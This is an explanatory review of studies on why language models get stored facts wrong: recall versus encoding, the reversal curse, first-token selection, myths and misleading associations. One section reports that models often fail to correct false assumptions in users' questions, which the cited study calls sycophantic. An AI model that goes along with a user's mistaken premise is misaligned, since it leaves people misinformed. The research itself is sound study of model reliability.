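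Gemini-3-Pro's extra errors on obscure subjects are therefore mostly divergence, with ignorance accounting for only about a sixth of them. The recall gap was also much larger than the encoding gap in nine other models, including all the largest. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma3 models. In the 4-billion-parameter one, for example, rarity affected encoding far more than in the large models. The older explanation may well have been right for many of the models that Kandpal and Mallen tested, but neither team ran an encoding test to confirm it.

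Gemini-3-Pro missed 15 percent of even the popular facts it had encoded. Page views measure how many people visit a page, not how often a fact appears in training text, and Calderon and colleagues expect a direct count of those appearances to show an even stronger effect. Ye and colleagues probed OLMo 2 for entities that appeared just once in its training data. Their results support the idea that models can store rare facts, though a probe is a different test from text completion.

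### Recognising an answer to a reversed question

Every model except Gemini-2.5-Flash recalled fewer encoded facts when the question was reversed. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent in the direct direction and 74.0 percent in reverse. This gap is far smaller than the one Berglund and colleagues found for GPT-4, but WikiProfile's reverse questions were also easier. They include enough detail to single out one answer, such as both a film's director and the festival where it premiered, whereas the questions for GPT-4 gave only a parent's name.

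The direction of the question still mattered. The larger models failed only the reverse questions for 40 to 50 percent of the facts they didn't know, and failed questions in both directions for another 15 to 30 percent. The encoding test might have favoured direct questions, because both have the same answer. But the gap remained when the researchers included facts the models hadn't encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

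The disadvantage disappeared when the models had four options to choose from. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. In an August 2026 summary of the work, Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a recall problem, and that the models don't simply lack the link in one direction.

The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence than it seems. When "Love and Money" is among the options, a model can start from the band and check whether its bassist was Bobby Paterson, which is the order in which Wikipedia gives the fact. The model could then pick the right option even if it had stored nothing that leads from Paterson to the band.

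Work on how models learn such facts fits this interpretation. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on a relation in one direction leaves the weights for the other direction at zero, so the right answer to a reversed question scores the same as every wrong one. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that the training methods they studied for reducing the reversal curse work only if training explicitly makes the model predict the entity that comes first in the fact. Even then, probes and comparisons of the internal vectors suggested that the model stores the two directions as separate entries.

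A wrong answer to a reversed question can be both a recall failure and a storage problem. The model has encoded the fact, since it can reproduce it in the original order, but the link required to answer the reversed question may not exist. Rewording the question wouldn't create that link, but asking it in the original direction could avoid the need for it.

In WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues ran 104 tests comparing Wikipedia-like with everyday wording, covering every model with and without thinking, and found no significant effect after correcting for the number of tests. Individual answers could still have changed from right to wrong if others changed from wrong to right. Both wordings were clear and neutral, so the result doesn't extend to prompts that contain an opinion or a misleading hint.

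### What thinking recovers

Models trained to think recovered, by thinking, 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. For GPT-5, the table implies 64 percent (21.5 out of 33.7 points). Thinking recovered only 5 to 20 percent of the facts that had failed the encoding test.

The difference suggests that thinking mostly gives access to stored facts. Thinking might instead produce more varied answers, so that a right one turns up more often, or let the model infer the answer from other facts. Variety can't be the main reason in models trained for thinking, because they gave the right answer more consistently when they thought first. Inference is harder to rule out, since a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. But WikiProfile's questions don't require several steps of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues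 consider recall the simpler explanation.

Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, cutting the gap between them from about 21 points to 12.5. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, leaving a gap of 2 points.

The Gemma3 models, which had no special training for thinking, didn't benefit in the same way. When prompted to reason step by step, the three larger ones more often produced at least one right answer but were right less consistently. More varied guessing is a plausible explanation for the gains. Asking a model to "think first" may therefore achieve much less than using one trained to do it.

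Strictly reversed facts remain difficult even with such training. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports an experiment with Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, where no other training text could help the model connect the description to the name. Training the model to think improved its accuracy, but it still did worse than a model with the facts in its prompt. In a successful case, the model recalled the description for a candidate name and gave that name as its answer because the description matched the one in the question. This let the model use the fact in the direction it had learned. The method works only if the right name comes up as a candidate, which is probably easier for a well-known person than for an invented one.

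### Doubts about the encoding test

*When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that some gap between the two tests is inevitable because the encoding test is lenient and the knowledge test is strict. If a model had a 92 percent chance of passing each of the four closed-book questions about an encoded fact, and the results were independent, it would pass all four only 72 percent of the time. The headline figure of 26 to 34 percent is therefore higher than the failure rate on a typical single question. Strictness doesn't explain the whole gap, though. GPT-5 failed at least one of just two direct questions on 17 percent of the facts it had encoded.

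According to the commentary, the contrast between rare and popular facts is more trustworthy because both groups were tested in the same way. But if models store rare facts more weakly, a lenient test could hide the difference. A hundred words of supporting text might be enough for models to recall nearly all the facts in both groups, and the difference would then appear only on the harder closed-book questions. Calderon and colleagues found that encoding stayed close to its ceiling when they raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, so a low pass mark doesn't explain the high scores. However, they used the same supporting text at every pass mark.

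If rare facts are hard to recall because the model has stored them weakly, its errors still aren't plain ignorance, because it can produce the facts in a suitable context. But more training text about those facts could then help, as Kandpal and colleagues' results would suggest, in addition to the changes in post-training that Calderon and colleagues recommend.

A more direct problem is that a model could pass the encoding test by guessing. The text before Paterson's name includes the fact that Love and Money formed in Glasgow in 1985 and the names of three other members, which could help a model guess the missing name without having stored it. Calderon and colleagues tried to select only facts that can't be guessed from the context. Given the same contexts, Gemma3-1B passed the test on just 14 percent of facts, so the answers can't have been obvious, though a much stronger model could still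 guess better.

The estimate for rare facts is quite sensitive to guessing from context. If Gemini-3-Pro had guessed one in ten of the rare facts it appeared to have encoded, and couldn't answer the closed-book questions about them, its true encoding rate for rare facts would be about 85 percent. If the figures for popular facts stayed the same, encoding and recall would then each account for about 12 of the 24 points. There is no evidence that guessing was this common. As with Ye and colleagues' probe, testing the models on similar texts about events after their training would be a good check.

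The choice of Wikipedia probably matters more than any of these details. The researchers chose facts from it because models were likely to have encoded them. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) instead looks for rare facts in text that data filters would normally discard. It also examines whether a model can recall different verified accounts of the same fact from several sources. A benchmark with a single right answer can't show whether a model that has stored one account has also stored the others.

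The newest models in WikiProfile are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Accuracy figures for later models come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall across economically relevant fields. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 57 percent and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro scored 56 percent. Gemini-3-Pro recalled 88 percent of WikiProfile's facts with thinking, so success on Wikipedia facts doesn't carry over to every subject. AA-Omniscience doesn't measure encoding separately, so the later models' higher scores could come from more stored facts or from better recall. The 32 percent of questions that Claude Fable 5.1 didn't answer correctly could involve facts it hadn't stored, facts it had stored but didn't give, or both.

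## Why the model picks a wrong first word for a stored answer

Many recall failures happen at the first token of the answer. A model that starts with "Rome" can hardly answer "Florence". The first token also seems to be the hardest to produce. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) traced correct answers such as "New York City" through the layers of several open models. The first token emerged in later layers than the second and third, so once the model had produced "New", "York" took less computation.

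### Reading and writing the right token

A study of first-token selection divides the process into two steps, "read" and "write". The read step succeeds if a decoder can find the right token in the model's middle layers, and the write step succeeds if that token ranks first after the last layer. If the read step succeeds but the write step fails, the stated answer diverges from information inside the model.

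Eight models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, answered 14 to 28 percent of 500 PopQA questions correctly. Depending on the model, the right first token failed to rank first on 358 to 426 of the questions, in many cases probably because the model had not stored the answer.

A failure counts as readable if the right token's best score in the middle layers beats the best score of every decoy. The decoys come from answers to other questions of the same kind, so a hidden state that indicated only "some city" would not pass. The researchers used three readers: the logit lens, a tuned version that first learns to translate a middle-layer state into a final-layer one, and a probe trained on other questions to pick out the right token. As a control, they also trained a copy of the probe on random labels.

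| Reader | Readable failures, range over eight models (percent) |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8 |
| Tuned lens | 33.3–42.5 |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8 |
| All three agree | 9.8–16.0 |
| Probe with random labels | 10.0–14.9 |

The results depend heavily on the choice of reader. Given their individual rates on Llama-3.1-8B, the three readers would agree about 5 percent of the time if they were independent, but they agreed 13 percent of the time. They therefore detect something in common, though most readable failures are readable to only some of them. The control also shows that a token can outscore its decoys by chance, so the trained probe's lead of 14 to 21 points over the control is better evidence of latent knowledge than any of the raw rates.

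These figures come from a corrected version of the work. In the earlier version, the researchers mistakenly applied the model's final rescaling step twice. In that version, the reconstructed top token for Qwen2.5-3B matched the model's actual top token only 16 percent of the time. The researchers have withdrawn their earlier claim that some models fail because right answers are weak and others because wrong answers are strong.

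### The selection margin

The selection margin measures how far the right token is from winning:

selection margin = logit of the right token − logit of its strongest rival

In an invented example, a question asks where a minor painter was born. The right answer is "Florence", and the strongest rival is "Rome". After the last layer, "Florence" has a logit of 11 and "Rome" has 13. The margin is −2, which makes "Rome" about 7.4 times as likely as "Florence".

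A negative margin could mean that the right token has too little support or that the rival has too much. To find out which, the researchers edited the final hidden state *h*:

h′ = h + (T − u·h) u

Here *u* is the unit vector in the direction that raises the right token's logit, and u·h is how far the state already points in that direction, called the answer support. *T* is the median answer support in questions the model got right. The edit therefore gives the right token the support it typically has when the model answers correctly. For example, if the edit brought "Florence" to a logit of 14 and left "Rome" at 13, the model would pick "Florence".

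This edit put the right token first in 83 to 92 percent of failures, compared with at most 0.6 percent for a random change of the same size. Setting the rival's support to its usual level worked in only 3 to 8 percent, although a third token may sometimes have taken the lead instead. In most failures, the right token seems to have had unusually low support and the rival about its usual level.

In 7 to 16 percent of failures, the rival token was so strong that the right token would have lost even with normal support. This was more common among small models in the newer Qwen3 family. In that family, the edit fixed 47 percent of first tokens in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 85 percent in the 14-billion-parameter model.

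The experiment shows where the shortfall lies at the end of the computation, but its high success rate doesn't show that the models knew the answers. The researchers had to know the right token to make the edit, and the same boost for "Venice" would probably have put "Venice" first.

### Readable answers were not nearly said

Readable failures tended to be harder to repair than others, which suggests that they were not near misses with the answer about to come out. The edit fixed 74 to 90 percent of them, depending on the model and reader, compared with 83 to 92 percent of all failures. The researchers also paired each failure that the logit lens could read with an unreadable one that had a similar margin. The readable failures recovered less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 points, though in three models the difference could be chance.

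The design of the edit may explain part of this. It raises every right token to the same level of support, and the readable ones started closer to that level, so they got a smaller push to close a similar gap. An equal push for both groups would be a fairer comparison. Even so, the results don't support the idea that the model is close to giving a readable answer, since a token can beat all its decoys halfway through the network and still be well behind at the end.

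The readable signal does affect the output. When the researchers removed the right token's direction at the layer where it was easiest to read, the final margin fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. They call this result provisional because the older runs matched some records by question text alone. The signal seems to reach the last layer but to be too weak to make the right token the model's top choice.

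In other tasks, late layers lower the probability of the right answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examines models that miscount the characters in a word. It reports that probes could find the right count inside the models, but that the small network in the final layer then removed about 7.5 percent of the right answer's probability. Reading the answer from an earlier layer might help with such a failure, but it would help less with a fact whose support was weak in every layer.

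### A right start and a wrong name

Correcting the first token often didn't correct the full answer. In the first-token study, making the edit during generation and letting the model continue by itself produced the right first token in 83 to 93 percent of the failures, but the right full answer in only 30 to 38 percent. Some names share a first token, so the model can continue from the right token to the wrong name.

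Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, studied wrong answers from nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models. They added up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. The total was at least 0.2 in 16 to 47 percent of errors, and this share rose with model size. But about four-fifths of those wrong answers began with a right token and went wrong later, for example with "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability on "Adam" may have come from "Adam Levine" all along, so it is weak evidence that the model knew the answer was "Adam Smith".

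In the clearer cases, which made up 3 to 10 percent of all errors, the model gave a right start a probability of at least 0.2 and still chose a different token. In one case, where the answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, the right starts had a combined probability of 0.50, split mainly between "Saint", "St" and "C". The model chose "Mos" because it was the most likely single token, at 0.31. Counting the variants together would have given the right answer.

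Such splitting mostly disappears in large post-trained models, where the wrong token becomes more probable. Its average probability in these cases rose from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 in base models of every size. Post-training appears to concentrate probability on one first token whether or not it is correct, so a model may still know the answer even when it gives a wrong first token high probability.

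### Why frequent tokens start ahead

The selection margin can be split in another way. The researchers behind the first-token study averaged the final hidden states over all 500 questions and computed the logits that this average state would produce. The result is a baseline that doesn't depend on any particular question:

selection margin = baseline margin + question-specific margin

In the invented example, suppose the average state gives "Florence" a logit of 4 and "Rome" 7, a baseline margin of −3. The question about the painter adds 7 to "Florence" and 6 to "Rome", a question-specific margin of +1. This shifts the total margin towards the right city, Florence, but only to −2, so "Rome" still has the higher logit.

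In the real models, the baseline favoured the rival in 67 to 82 percent of failures. Baseline logits also correlated with how frequent a token is in ordinary text, at 0.50 to 0.57. Token frequency is separate from the popularity of a question's subject, since the birthplace of an obscure painter can be a very common word.

A bias towards frequent tokens also appears much earlier in the network. Gupta and colleagues found that in over 75 percent of cases, Pythia-6.9B's top candidate after the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of cases for the final output. Later layers replaced most of the early candidates as information from the context built up.

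Removing the lean toward frequent tokens rarely corrected the first token. In the first-token study, deleting the direction associated with frequency from the final state put the right token first in only 2 to 5 percent of failures, compared with 0.5 to 2 percent for a random deletion of the same size. The right token's margin improved by about 1.1 logits in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.3 in Mistral-7B, which was usually too little to put it first.

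There are two likely reasons. First, the correlation is 0.57, so frequency accounts for at most a third of the variation in the baseline. Second, the deletion helps all rare tokens alike. If "Rome" loses its advantage, both "Siena" and "Florence" benefit, and the right answer still lacks support of its own.

### When one format succeeds and another fails

That support can depend even on the layout of the prompt. The same researchers asked their questions in four formats. One used the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" after a short instruction, another used "Q:" and "A:", and a third ended with "The answer is". For 18 to 45 of the 500 questions, depending on the model, one format produced the right answer and another failed at the first token.

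The model answers 4 to 9 percent of questions correctly in one format but not in another, which shows that it has latent knowledge of those answers even when it fails. Calderon and colleagues found no overall effect of wording, but such cases may not show up in an average.

The researchers used the pairs for an activation patching experiment. They copied the hidden state at the last position of the successful prompt, three-quarters of the way through the network, into the run with the failing prompt, then let the remaining layers run as usual. This corrected the first token in 56 to 89 percent of the failing prompts. A state from a successful prompt about a different question corrected only 0 to 12 percent, so the copied state must have carried something specific to the fact, beyond a general tendency to produce an answer.

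The formats had therefore already produced different internal states before the last quarter of the network. Copying only the outputs of the small networks in the last quarter also worked in 50 to 90 percent of cases, and copying the outputs of a band of middle layers worked in 39 to 74 percent. The experiment doesn't show where the difference first arose, and the number of pairs per model was small. The five Qwen3 models, with 60 pairs each, gave similar results.

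A correct answer can also be scored as wrong because of its format. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) describes 300 trivia questions that, under a strict text match, a base model answered correctly and a version with further training got wrong. In 77 percent of cases, the new answer failed only because it was too wordy or in the wrong format, and a prompt with four worked examples recovered 90 percent of the original answers. This was less of a risk in the first-token study, because every prompt contained three worked examples and the scoring accepted alternative names.

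### Supplying the first token

If the first token is the obstacle, giving it to the model should help. Sok, Yeom and colleagues tested this in *On the Tip of the Tongue* with first-token cueing. They place the first token of the right answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. The method doesn't require access to hidden states.

The experiments covered 16 open models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and three sets of English trivia and search questions. The main results cover answers of at least two tokens, so the cue was never the whole answer. The cue corrected 22 percent of errors in the smallest model and 41 to 49 percent in every model with 3 billion parameters or more. In those larger models, it also made 4 to 12 percent of the right answers wrong.

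Starting the answer with a random token lowered accuracy by 23 points on average. For two Llama models, Sok and colleagues also tried the most likely wrong token, which lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points. A neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", changed accuracy by less than one point in the smaller model.

The cue worked best when the model had already ranked the right token near the top. It fixed 66 percent of errors when that token had ranked second to fifth, and 30 percent when it had ranked below 1,000th. Gekhman and colleagues' probe had likewise favoured some right answers that the model almost never produced.

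### How much the cue gives away

The cue contains part of the answer, so it could help even a model that doesn't know the answer. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics could guess Paris after seeing a "P". Longer first tokens produced larger gains, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from leaked information.

Sok and colleagues tested this in four models with a crossed-cue control. They selected questions for which the right first token wasn't among the model's likely candidates, and paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two that ask for a place. They ran each question once with its own right token and once with its partner's. The main comparison used cases where the model had given the two tokens similar probabilities beforehand. Each token was right for one question and wrong for the other, so effects of the token itself cancelled out.

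Sok and colleagues found that the model was more confident after the right start than after the wrong one in 60 to 67 percent of questions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They measured confidence by how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few next tokens. If the cue only narrowed the options, the model should have been equally confident after both starts.

The effect was stronger than that modest average suggests on the questions where the cue worked. In Llama-3.1 8B, the right cue led to the right answer 30.1 percent of the time, and the wrong cue almost never did. Picking the more confident of the two continuations gave the right answer 25.3 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent for picking at random. So when the right cue worked, the model was more confident in that continuation roughly five times in six. Some of this could reflect partial knowledge.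 For instance, knowing a person's nationality would make certain names more likely even if the model hadn't stored the exact answer.

Comparing the cue's corrections with the models' own reasoning gives a rough idea of how much the cue leaks. Sok and colleagues had two Llama models reason through each question 16 times without a cue, and checked whether any attempt was right. Among the questions that the cue corrected, the 8-billion-parameter model had at least one right attempt on 77 percent, and the 70-billion-parameter model on 62 percent. The models could sometimes produce these answers without the cue, though 16 attempts also allow for lucky guesses.

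The cue still corrected some errors that reasoning never solved, 27 percent of them for the smaller model and 34 percent for the larger. If all of those corrections were guesses from the cue and none of the others were, leaked information would account for 23 percent of the smaller model's gain and 38 percent of the larger one's. If guessing succeeded at the same rate on every error, the shares would be 57 and 72 percent. Neither assumption is quite right, but leakage probably explains a substantial part of the gain, though not all of it. The proportion of errors that cueing corrects therefore overestimates recall failure.

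The model has much more trouble finding the right start on its own. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B try each of the 36 letters and digits as the first character of its answer. At least one of the 36 resulting answers was right for 64 percent of questions, but choosing the most probable one raised accuracy only from 50.0 to 52.2 percent. When the model's own first character was wrong, the model continued the right character more confidently than the typical alternative 83 percent of the time, but more confidently than its own wrong choice only 40 percent of the time.

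## Popular misconceptions and misleading associations

Some questions have a wrong answer that is more familiar than the right one. For instance, text about breaking a mirror often mentions seven years of bad luck. With a popular misconception like this, the training text supports the wrong answer. In most of the first-token failures, by contrast, the right token lacked support while the competing token had about the usual amount.

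### How training text teaches a myth

A base model's probabilities tend towards the frequencies in its training text. Suppose 60 percent of the passages that answer a question repeat a myth and 40 percent correct it. A perfectly trained model would give the myth a probability of 0.6. If the software always picks the most likely answer, the model repeats the myth every time, even though it has also learned the correction. More training on the same text wouldn't help, because 0.6 already matches the training text.

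*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines imitative falsehoods as false answers that are likely under the training text. GPT-3's answer of 14,812 for the product of 1,241 and 123 is instead an ordinary failure to learn, since no body of text would have taught it that answer. A larger model should make fewer such errors but produce more imitative falsehoods, because it matches its training text more closely.

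To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tried an initial set on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" counted as truthful.

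The best-performing model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17 percent less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave an unhelpful description of glass, while the largest repeated the superstition about bad luck.

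Odd phrasing doesn't seem to explain why larger models did worse. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores. Selecting questions that GPT-3 got wrong lowered its score, but the GPT-Neo/J models showed the same trend without any such selection. All of these models are now old, and most had no post-training.

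The results give little sign that GPT-3 knew the correct answers. In the best setup, only 21 percent of its answers were both true and informative. Other prompts changed how often it was truthful but did not significantly change that share, so better prompts seem to have mostly replaced false answers with non-committal ones.

### Newer models and the way a myth is put

More recent models reject most well-known myths when asked about them directly. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models to answer "True" or "False" to 50 statements from a book of psychological myths, such as that people use only 10 percent of their brains. With a neutral prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 accepted 8 percent of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22 percent and GPT-4o 24 percent. The human acceptance rates used for comparison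 were 51 and 63 percent.

However, every statement was a myth, so a model biased towards answering "False" would have scored well without knowing anything about psychology. Such a bias can be strong; for example, Villuri and colleagues' small model answered "YES" to every logic problem. Some of the supposed myths are also debatable, such as the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatise people.

The answers depended heavily on what else was in the prompt. Koopman and Zuccon had a model write a short passage in favour of each myth, then included that passage in the prompt as information for answering the question. Acceptance rose to 65 percent for Llama 3.3, 51 percent for Gemini and 41 percent for GPT-4o, but was 4 percent for Llama 4. If rejecting a myth under the neutral prompt counts as knowing it is false, Gemini's answers diverged from what it knew on roughly 40 percent of the myths. But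 the prompt asked for an answer "given the following information", so Gemini may have been reporting what the passage implied.

A myth can also enter a question as an unstated assumption. *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior* (Richter, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini on myths about the brain and learning. One is that people learn better when taught in their preferred learning style, such as visual or auditory. Asked directly whether each statement was correct, the models judged about 80 percent of them correctly, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Excels at Spotting Brain Myths* (2025). In an earlier survey, British and Dutch teachers accepted 49 percent of such myths.

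The researchers then rewrote the statements as questions a teacher might ask. The statement about learning styles became a request for teaching ideas for "my visual learners". The models often failed to point out the misconceptions in these questions. Telling them to base their answers on scientific evidence made little difference, but telling them to correct unsupported assumptions helped considerably.

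*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) reports that three models had a higher error rate than 178 people on statements about autism, 44.8 percent compared with 36.2 percent, but the human figure is inconsistent with the paper's item-by-item results. In those results, people accepted an average of 22 percent of the myths and failed to accept 28 percent of the facts, so their overall error rate should be between 22 and 28 percent. People's average rate of agreement across all the statements, true and false, was about 37 percent, so the study may have compared rates of agreement instead of rates of error.

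### Does the model also hold the correction?

Researchers could test whether a model that repeats a myth also knows the correction by asking about the same myth in a neutral or expert framing. They could also check whether the model ranks the correct answer above the myth when it sees both, or whether a probe trained on other topics can distinguish the two. Any such test has to include true statements, because otherwise a model that tends to say "False" regardless of the statement would appear to know the correction.

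Koopman and Zuccon argue that their models already knew the corrections. They asked the models to explain why each statement was a myth, then supplied that explanation as information. Acceptance of the myths fell to zero for three models and to 8 percent for GPT-4o. This is weak evidence that the models knew the corrections, because the researchers had already told them that each statement was a myth. Models also wrote passages defending the same myths, so arguing for a position doesn't show that a model has stored it as true.

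The results on teachers' questions are stronger evidence, because the instruction to correct unsupported assumptions doesn't identify the faulty assumption or provide the facts. A model that then explains that matching lessons to learning styles doesn't improve results must already have had that information. But the instruction is still a hint that something may be wrong, and it might lead a model to object to sound assumptions too. Failing to mention a misconception is also a milder failure than asserting it, since a list of activities for "visual learners" can be useful even if the theory behind the request is wrong.

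Some evidence also comes from base models. The TruthfulQA labels that Wen and colleagues got from a base model were as useful for training as the correct labels. The model could therefore apparently tell most myths from corrections, although surface cues in the answers may have helped.

Newer models have often learned the corrections to well-known myths. It is less clear how often they repeat a myth whose correction they have learned, because these studies report averages for each kind of prompt and don't compare answers about the same myth across prompts.

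### Errors that look like recall

An association can mislead a model without being a popular belief. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model might name Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. Cheang and colleagues distinguish such associated errors, which depend strongly on what the model has learned about the subject, from unassociated errors. An unassociated error would be answering "Portland" when asked for the birthplace of an obscure person about whom the model has learned almost nothing.

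The study tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 prompts each, asking for people's parents, spouses and birth dates. The Obama example is only an illustration, since none of the prompts asked for birthplaces. For each answer, the study reran the model with attention to the person's name blocked and measured how much the output probabilities changed. It labelled a wrong answer an associated error if blocking changed the probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, and an unassociated error otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

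Cheang and colleagues then tested how well various signals could distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The AUROCs were:

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
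| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every signal detected unassociated errors well. For associated errors, the probes were only modestly better than guessing, and the answer's probability and the person's popularity were useless. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed also struggled with associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.62 for Llama, compared with 0.84 for unassociated errors.

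The hidden states suggest why. By layer 25 of Llama, the states for different people had moved far apart both when the model answered correctly and when it made associated errors, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 in each group (1 means the vectors point the same way). For unassociated errors the average was still about 0.5, because the name had changed the state less. A probe can easily detect whether the model is drawing on information about a particular person, but that doesn't show whether the information answers the question.

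Some of the resemblance between these errors and correct answers comes from the labelling, which selected errors that depended on the name at least as strongly as a typical correct answer does. A probe on attention to the name was therefore likely to perform poorly. But the labelling did not use the hidden states at the name, and they showed the same contrast.

The resemblance also makes it hard to train a model to decline such questions. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors while still answering 1,000 it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82 percent of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28 percent of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5 percent it refused among questions it had originally answered correctly. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal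 rate for them only to 33 percent.

Associated errors were more common for famous people. For the people with the most Wikipedia page views, 52 percent of Llama's answers were correct, 14 percent were associated errors and 34 percent were unassociated errors. For the least viewed, the figures were 5, 1 and 94 percent. Associated errors made up about 29 percent of all errors for the most viewed group and 1 percent for the least viewed. Even for famous people, most errors were unassociated, the kind that probes detect well.

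### When the association is all the model has

Cheang and colleagues did not test whether their models could give the right answer in another context, so an associated error could mean either that the model's answer diverged from what it knew or that the model did not know the answer. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) show in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* that ignorance alone can produce an error that looks like knowledge.

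Researchers trained small models on 10,000 invented people, whose surnames determined facts such as their birth city with probability ρ. Otherwise, the researchers picked the fact at random. They then asked the models about people who weren't in the training data, whose details the models could not have stored. Some detection methods worked well when ρ was zero, but most of them, including linear probes, failed when it was 0.9. Training models to refuse questions about unknown people also became less effective as ρ rose, and models with up to a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones.

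At a ρ of 0.9, a guess based on the surname is right at least nine times in ten, so high confidence is reasonable on average even though the model has no information about the individual. When such a guess is wrong, a probe can't find the right answer because the model doesn't store it.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models, including GPT-5, on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. They measured how often the entities in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. Models were more confident and consistent when this overlap was greater. At the highest overlap, most detection methods were barely better than guessing for two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. However, overlap is only a rough measure of misleading association, because true answers also often appear alongside the subject of the question.

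### Confident errors on known facts

A confident error counts as divergence only if the model knows the right answer, so its knowledge has to be tested separately. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters thousands of trivia questions, six times each. It counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were. The models knew roughly two-thirds of the answers in one dataset and a third in the other.

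The researchers then put different instructions before the questions. Some asked for accuracy, some imitated ordinary requests for help, and others set up a persona or a story about a weak student. Depending on the model, dataset and instructions, the models got 4 to 14 percent of the known facts wrong. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it named the Arctic fox.

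If six right answers show that a model knows a fact, all these errors are cases where its answers diverge from what it knows. But some may only reflect unstable recall, since a model that gets a fact right 90 percent of the time has a 53 percent chance of getting it right in all six independent attempts. The format also changed, from three worked examples in the knowledge test to one in the later prompts.

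To check that the knowledge was there, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal states while it answers:

new state = old state + α × (average state for correct answers − average state for errors)

Here α sets the strength of the change. The added vector came from other questions, so it didn't contain the missing fact. Steering corrected 13 to 21 percent of errors on known facts and 5 to 7 percent of errors on unknown facts. This difference supports dividing facts into known and unknown, though steering left most errors on known facts uncorrected.

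Simhi and colleagues also measured how certain the models were when they got known facts wrong, using the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and how much repeated answers varied in meaning. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated errors from correct answers, but 9 to 43 percent of the errors still fell on the certain side. Combined with the error rates for ordinary-looking prompts, this implies that the models were confidently wrong on at most about 5 percent of the facts they knew.

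The same questions tended to produce these confident errors under different prompts, and the overlap was greater than for random samples of errors of the same size. For Mistral on one dataset, with certainty measured by the first token's probability, the average overlap between two prompts was 41 percent for confident errors and 14 percent for random samples.

In Simhi and colleagues' tests on general trivia, methods that flag uncertain answers missed many of the confident errors, but linear probes detected them almost as well as other errors. This seems to conflict with the weak probe results for associated errors, but some of those may have involved facts the models had never stored, while the trivia errors all involved facts the models could normally produce. The trivia results also don't show how well probes would detect errors on popular misconceptions.

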